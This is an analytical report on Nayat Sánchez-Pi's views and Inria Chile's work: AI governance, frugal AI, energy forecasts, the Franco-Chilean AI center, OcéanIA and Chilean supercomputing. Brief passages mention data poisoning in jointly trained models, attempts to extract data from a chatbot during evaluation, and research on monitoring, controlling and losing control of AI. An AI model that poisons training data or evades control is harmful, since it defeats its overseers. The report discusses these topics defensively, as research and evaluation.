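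Oversight from design to deployment fits more easily with the European-style bill, which puts duties on developers as well as users. The government's version could achieve something similar if Chile's health, labour and consumer laws already cover faulty AI, but a patient harmed by the second eye model would depend on how well those laws cover such cases. It is unclear from Sánchez-Pi's 2023 remarks which version she would prefer.

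### Trust and open science

Sánchez-Pi treats distrust as a problem to fix, and the roadmap calls the public's view of AI "very frequently" simplistic and negative. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to this framing, arguing that the aim should be for people to trust what is trustworthy and distrust what is not. Patients at the rural clinic would be right to distrust the second model. Sánchez-Pi might well accept this, since she wants governance as well as trust, but a campaign to restore confidence could succeed without making any system safer.

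Open science is the part of her answer that best meets O'Neill's objection. If the hospital published its code, its test photographs and the model, researchers elsewhere could test the model on photographs from their own cameras and report that it failed. But someone would still have to pay for these checks. Medical photographs are also personal data, so the privacy she wants to protect limits the openness she recommends. Her "moral project" would presumably settle such conflicts, but it is unclear from the summary who would draw it up or what it would forbid.

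### Frugal AI and the electricity forecast

Frugal AI is AI designed to need little computing power, energy or data. At the Santiago forum, Sánchez-Pi said frugality was "a direct and central axis of work" for Inria in Chile and France because of its commitment to fighting climate change. She mentioned GreenAI, a project to reduce AI's carbon footprint.

The roadmap lists several methods, including building chips for one kind of calculation and storing a model's numbers less precisely. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32, for example, cuts the memory a model needs by three quarters, often with little loss of accuracy. Transfer learning and active learning, which the roadmap also recommends where data are scarce, save computing power too. Engineers can also let a model grow only as complex as its task requires.

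Sánchez-Pi and her co-authors write that the resources required to apply leading methods have increased 300,000-fold. The figure originally described growth in the computation used to train the largest models between 2012 and 2018. It did not measure the resources needed to apply AI, or energy use, which rose more slowly because chips became more efficient.

The roadmap also justifies frugality as a way to widen access to AI, which may be the better argument for Latin America. Expensive hardware keeps universities, small firms and governments from using AI even when the code is free. A model that runs on an ordinary computer helps a rural clinic whether or not it makes a measurable difference to the climate. The effect on total energy use is less certain, because people use AI more when it becomes cheaper to run. If the energy needed for each query halves and the number of queries triples,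 total consumption rises by half.

According to Inria Chile, Sánchez-Pi made the much stronger claim on CNN Chile's *Futuro 360* that digital technologies would account for about half of electricity use by 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double their use in 2025. In its April 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, the IEA had projected a slightly lower figure of 945 terawatt-hours, or just under 3% of the world's electricity in 2030.

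Data centres are only part of digital technology, which also includes telephone networks, computers and phones, so the 3% figure alone does not disprove her claim. Jens Malmodin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the whole sector used about 4% of the world's electricity in 2020, with data centres accounting for roughly a quarter of that. Even if networks and devices doubled their share of the world's electricity by 2030, the total would be about 9%, and no plausible adjustment would bring it near half.

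Her figure resembles one in a 2015 paper by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, who estimated that communication technology could use as much as 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. That was their worst case, which assumed that efficiency would improve very little. Their expected case was 21% and their best case 8%. If this was her source, she or her translator presented the worst case as a forecast.

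In the same interview she called AI a major emitter of CO2, which is an exaggeration. The IEA attributed about 180 million tonnes of emissions to the electricity that all data centres used in 2024, or around 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel, and AI accounted for only part of that. There is still a case for frugality, because AI's electricity use is growing fast and a large data centre can strain a local grid.

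### Which risks she names

In her own statements, Sánchez-Pi stresses bias, unequal access, the mishandling of personal data and AI's environmental cost. The roadmap adds unemployment, fake news and a danger it calls a "Brave New Big Brother", in which companies that know people's preferences covertly nudge them and might end up dictating to them. Mediabanco lists her as an expert at a workshop in Buenos Aires on AI's ethical dilemmas, including human rights and security, but does not quote her.

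Durán now attributes the danger mainly to people's intentions and conduct. In September 2026 he said that AI was not a risk in itself and that the threat lay in irresponsible use, according to Ferraro (2026), in *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia*. The eye clinic is a difficult case for this view, because its staff could use the second model with good intentions and exactly as instructed, and it would still misdiagnose more than a fifth of their patients. Durán could reply that buying a model without testing it locally is irresponsible, but then "irresponsible use" would cover almost every technical failure. His view is also hard to reconcile with Sánchez-Pi's support for open source, since anyone can download an open model, including people who mean harm.

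Neither the roadmap nor the summaries of the forum and the CNN Chile interview mention human extinction or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. The roadmap states at the outset that it covers only short- to medium-term action, not AI's long-term impact. The two summaries are brief and deal with other subjects, so they are not evidence that she either dismisses these risks or is concerned about them.

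Sánchez-Pi's institute, Inria Chile, co-organised a forum in Valparaíso in October 2025 at which the computer scientist Raquel Pezoa presented the international AI safety report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. In its account of the event, Inria Chile (2025) lists malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks as the report's main concerns. The report discusses loss of control under malfunction, but the account does not mention it. The account also does not list Sánchez-Pi among the speakers.

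## What she wants public research centres to do

Sánchez-Pi runs the Binational Center, so its plans help show what she thinks a public research centre is for. At its launch in Paris on 10 February 2025, she said it would "connect both AI ecosystems: the Chilean and the French". This would expand talent, computing infrastructure, software infrastructure and good data. In Inria Chile's *Franco-Chilean Scientific and University Cooperation Days* (2025), an account of a conference held that April, she describes the Center as "serving as a bridge" between Europe and Latin America.

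The four capacities depend on one another. Someone who wants to build a translator for Mapudungun, the Mapuche language, needs recordings, code, time on a fast computer and a supervisor who has done similar work. If a Chilean university has the recordings and a French laboratory has the rest, a link between them makes the project possible. But they can only share what one of them already has, so if nobody has recorded enough Mapudungun, someone in southern Chile still has to do it.

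### The agreement and the five priorities

Presidents Gabriel Boric and Emmanuel Macron presided over the signing in November 2024. According to Inria Chile's *The Chilean Ministry of Science and Inria announce the creation* (2024), the agreement commits the two countries to joint AI projects, exchanges of students and researchers, and partnerships in fields such as oceans, astronomy and critical materials. It has six pillars:

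- evaluation of AI
- generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt
- AI for science, and other sciences for AI
- frugal and embedded AI
- innovation
- support for public policy

By April 2025 Sánchez-Pi was also presenting 15 specific objectives. Inria Chile published no budget for the Center with either the agreement or the launch, although in the 2021 roadmap she and her co-authors had criticised national AI strategies for the same omission.

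In Paris she reduced the programme to five priorities for 2025. The table compares them with what Inria Chile had reported by mid-October 2026.

| Priority for 2025 | French partners named | Reported by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation and security | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | A project on language models' cultural knowledge, without INESIA |
| Generative AI for low-resource languages | None | The same cultural project |
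| Shared computing and open-source software | GENCI, the national supercomputing agency; AI Factory France; Software Heritage | No sharing arrangement |
| More research internships | Inria | 13 students sent to France in 2026 and nine chosen for the next round |
| A Franco-Chilean AI summit in Chile | Nine AI research clusters | No summit |

The gaps in the table are weak evidence because they are based largely on the institute's lists of headlines. Inria Chile's list of Franco-Chilean news omits the forum that the institute co-organised in Valparaíso in October 2025, so it may omit other events. But it does include a visit by French diplomats in June 2026, and a summit with nine French research clusters would have been bigger news.

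### Language models and Latin American culture

Inria Chile (2026) describes the cultural project, LLACA, as a collaboration between the institute, the University of Chile and an Inria team in Paris. They are building structured databases about the cultures of under-represented regions and want to feed these into language models to reduce bias. In September 2026 Inria Chile opened registration for a regional datathon where participants would evaluate models' sociocultural knowledge.

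Researchers from the same three institutions, as well as CENIA and the Catholic University of Chile, have published a related data set. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata to test models for bias about Latin America. Sánchez-Pi is not one of the authors. Wikipedia makes such a test easy to build for many countries, but the test will probably leave out a village festival that has no article.

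LLACA fits the language priority only loosely. Low-resource languages have little digital text, which is true of Mapudungun but not of Spanish. According to Inria Chile, the institute did present a Mapudungun-to-Spanish translation system, but it did so on 14 November 2024, a week before it announced the Center.

### Internships and joint research

Sánchez-Pi calls training through research "the driving force behind a digital transformation with profound social impact". Her institute's programme of three-month internships in France began in 2018. Five Chilean universities can each send up to five students a year. Eleven students went in 2025 and 13 in 2026, and the nine chosen in October 2026 for the next group will fill about a third of the 25 places.

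Inria's teams proposed more than 30 research topics for the 2026 group, so a lack of topics doesn't explain this. Students also seem interested in such work, since 139 applied for the 14 places in the institute's 2025 summer internships inside Chile. The following summer there were only eight places. The number of students going from France to Chile has grown a little, with a record five from French *grandes écoles* due in Santiago in 2026.

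Inria Chile says its training programmes benefited more than 230 people in the past year, though the groups it lists for 2025 total about 120. It also says Chile is short 6,000 digital specialists each year. Internships on this scale can't fill that gap, but they can produce people who later train others. More than 25 former interns have gone on to doctoral study.

In April 2026 the institute announced two joint research projects, both running until 2028. Inria Chile (2026) does not state a budget for either, and it is too early to expect results.

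RAISGATE, led by the University of O'Higgins and an Inria team on the Côte d'Azur, studies Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and must anticipate the other's reply. A forest agency, for example, must place its crews before it knows where fires will start. The researchers plan to build a decision tool for managing wildfires. They will also work on protecting AI systems that several organisations train together, where one participant could secretly add malicious data.

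MULTIMEDIAT brings together an Inria team in Paris, the University of Chile and CENIA. They want to build conversational agents that mediate political debates by analysing people's arguments, tone of voice, facial expressions and gestures. These agents would need careful evaluation before use, since one that misreads an accent or a gesture could favour one side without anybody noticing.

Both projects belong to Inria's Associate Teams programme, which has funded 39 projects with Chile since 2012. The Center issued the call for the 2026 round, but Inria manages the programme, according to Inria Chile's *Franco-Chilean Binational Center on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Much of the Center's output so far is therefore older Inria activity with a stronger focus on AI. That may be a sensible way to start without much new money, but it makes the Center's own contribution hard to measure.

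### Chile's supercomputers

In June 2025 Boric announced two supercomputing centres for AI, with 14 billion pesos (about $15 million) of public money divided equally between them. The University of Chile leads the one in Santiago, which is meant mainly for training large models. The company Tecnoera leads the other, in Viña del Mar, with two universities. That centre is meant for running existing models, including for small firms. Demand there may grow slowly, since Nogales puts AI adoption among Chilean companies at only 13.5%.

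Inria Chile (2025) calls itself an active member of both consortia but lists itself among the supporting institutions. CMM's *U. of Chile together with 64 institutions join forces to boost AI* names seven lead institutions for the Santiago project, and Inria Chile is not one of them. Both consortia are Chilean state projects, and the Binational Center can't take much credit for them.

Sánchez-Pi called the announcement "a crucial step for Chile's digital sovereignty" and, in the same statement, promised "an innovative model for sharing supercomputing infrastructure between France and Chile". She and her co-authors had not used the word "sovereignty" in the 2021 roadmap. She seems to see no tension between sovereignty and sharing, presumably because a country with its own machines can use another country's without relying on them entirely.

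### Making "trustworthy" checkable

The evaluation project with INESIA was supposed to produce methods, benchmarks and tools for measuring the reliability, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency of AI systems. This part of her programme could do the most to give "trustworthy AI" a definite meaning.

A chatbot might, for example, tell residents of a Chilean town which benefits they can claim. Evaluators could measure its reliability by asking it 500 questions with known answers. If it gets 475 right, it scores 95%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. With 50 questions, the margin would be about six points, too wide to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. To test robustness, they could ask the same questions with spelling mistakes and Chilean slang and see how far the score falls.

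Security is harder to measure. If evaluators make 300 attempts to extract another resident's data and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that attacks of the same kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. But a real attacker looks for kinds of attack that the evaluators didn't try. Transparency is hard to capture in a single score, though evaluators can check whether the supplier has disclosed its tests and whether the chatbot cites the rule behind each answer.

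The supplier's claim then becomes something like "version 3 answers at least 95% of these questions correctly and loses no more than three points when they are misspelled". Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test and may find the claim false. Somebody still has to decide whether 95% is enough and which errors a town should tolerate, because a benchmark can't be used to settle that. A wrong answer might send a resident on a wasted bus trip or lose them a month's income.

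Tests also lose their value if developers train on the answers. LLACA's researchers want both to evaluate models' cultural knowledge and to improve it, so they would need to keep some test questions out of the training data. Inria, one of the public bodies that make up INESIA, develops AI itself, so someone independent should test its systems.

Such a project would already have work to do in the region. According to vgaraujov (2026) in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, CENIA released the weights of Latam-GPT, the numbers that make the model run, on 1 June 2026 without any benchmark results. The blogger, a language-model researcher, ran an early independent evaluation instead of waiting for the technical report.

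### OcéanIA

OcéanIA is Sánchez-Pi's main example of a research centre in the region working on a global problem. Plankton take up carbon dioxide near the sea's surface, and some of that carbon sinks when they die. How much sinks depends partly on which organisms live where and what their genes allow them to do. In Inria Chile's *AI Action Summit*, she says the team is "unraveling the link between plankton genetics and climate regulation".

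Much of the evidence comes from seawater samples, such as those the research schooner *Tara* had just finished collecting along Chile's coast in May 2021, according to AIhub's *Understanding the oceans and climate change* (2021). These samples contain far more genetic material than people can sort by hand, and they cover only a few points in the ocean. Researchers can use machine learning to look for patterns that connect the genes with conditions such as temperature, and then estimate what lives in places the ship never visited. According to Inria Chile's *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling for Understanding Oceans and Climate Change*, the project aims to develop new methods in computing and mathematics and to apply them in work with other sciences.

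Inria gave OcéanIA €1.5 million from November 2020 to October 2024, according to Inria Chile. That is about €375,000 a year for a team of about 20 people at eight institutions, so many of their salaries must have come from other budgets. The organisers of the 2025 Paris summit chose OcéanIA as one of 50 public-interest projects from more than 770 applications. Inria Chile reports "significant progress" and a working set of AI tools. The evidence of progress would be stronger if outside oceanographers used the tools, or if the models correctly predicted what later expeditions find.

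Sánchez-Pi directs OcéanIA from Santiago, and Chilean scientists are prominent in it, but the region has a much smaller role in its funding and agenda. The Paris Peace Forum credits Inria with "funding and implementation" and the Tara Ocean Foundation, also French, with "data and strategic goals".

The next stage has a different sponsor, Google's charitable arm, Google.org. In October 2026 Inria Chile announced a $2.5 million grant from Google.org for a digital twin of the ocean, a computer model that scientists keep updating to match measurements of the real ocean. The grant is larger than OcéanIA's entire original budget. It came from a $36 million programme for 17 organisations, which Google announced in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (Johnson, 2026).

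### Less dependence, or a different kind?

One way to judge the French partnership is to ask which of Sánchez-Pi's four capacities Chile would keep if the partnership ended next year. Chile would keep the software, at least where the code is open. Software Heritage, which the Center chose as a partner, is a public archive of source code that anyone can copy from. Chile would also keep any data it had stored in the country.

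It would keep only some of the talent. More than ten of the former interns who went on to doctorates chose Inria and three chose other French institutions, so around half may have studied in France. Some will come back, and those who stay abroad may still work with Chilean colleagues. It would also end access to French computers immediately.

Shared computing therefore shifts dependence to France more than it reduces it. This has advantages, because GENCI gives researchers free computing time for open research and European law protects personal data sent to France. But the French government would decide how much time Chileans get, and its priorities could change after the 2027 presidential election. Chile's own government has already changed since its science ministry and Inria signed the agreement. France's machines also run largely on American processors, so Chileans would still depend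 indirectly on an American supplier.

Written guarantees would help. Chile's agreements with foreign observatories generally reserve about 10% of telescope time for astronomers at Chilean institutions. A computing agreement could reserve a similar share of computing time, set a notice period, and include the right to take home any model trained on French machines. Inria Chile has not published any terms like these.

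The astronomy example also shows that Chile has something to bargain with. At the Center's side event in Paris, the French astronomer Guy Perrin stressed how much European astronomy relies on Chile's clear skies. Inria Chile's *International Cooperation for Public Interest AI* (2025) also reports that Thibaut Kleiner of the European Commission said Europe and Latin America share the principle that technology should serve people and not manipulate them. Aisén Etcheverry, then Chile's science minister, presented the Center as a vehicle for companies and universities from both regions. Shared principles make an agreement easier to reach, but they don't determine who gets computing time when it is scarce.

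Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, argues for regional institutions in RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He says Latin American countries share languages, history and many problems, which makes joint projects easier. He also argues that no single country can supply the computing that large models need, so the region should share computing resources. Regional institutions are also accountable to the region's governments and universities, unlike Sánchez-Pi, who reports to an institute with its head office in France.

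Soto's model has its own weakness because the partners mostly lack the same things. Brazil has nearly nine tenths of the region's graphics processors, so for most countries a regional computing network would largely mean borrowing from Brazil. Money is also scarce. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told the news agency AFP that Latam-GPT's tiny budget left it "no chance" of competing with the major models, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*.

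The two approaches overlap in practice. CENIA is a partner in MULTIMEDIAT and helps lead the Santiago supercomputer project. CENIA's manager, Rodrigo Durán, joined Sánchez-Pi on a panel about the Binational Center's field in April 2025. Chile could reasonably use the French link to train researchers and develop evaluation methods, since it keeps most of what it gains from those. Services that hospitals and ministries cannot do without should run on machines in Chile or under contracts that protect them. The Google grant shows that a French state partner has not replaced technology companies as a source of money.

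### Singapore and the military commission

Sánchez-Pi has also taken part in two international efforts on AI safety and military AI, but both produced joint texts. The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) lists her as a participant in its April 2025 meeting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which resulted from that meeting, lists her among its dozens of authors. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after their release.

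Her name on the document is evidence that she accepts these research priorities, including work on keeping control of powerful AI, which she does not mention in her own recorded statements on responsible AI. It does not show which parts she wrote or how serious she thinks the danger is. There is better evidence that she considers evaluation a priority, because she had made it one at the Binational Center two months before the conference.

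HCSS lists Sánchez-Pi as one of the experts of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023. The commission published its main report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether the report names her.
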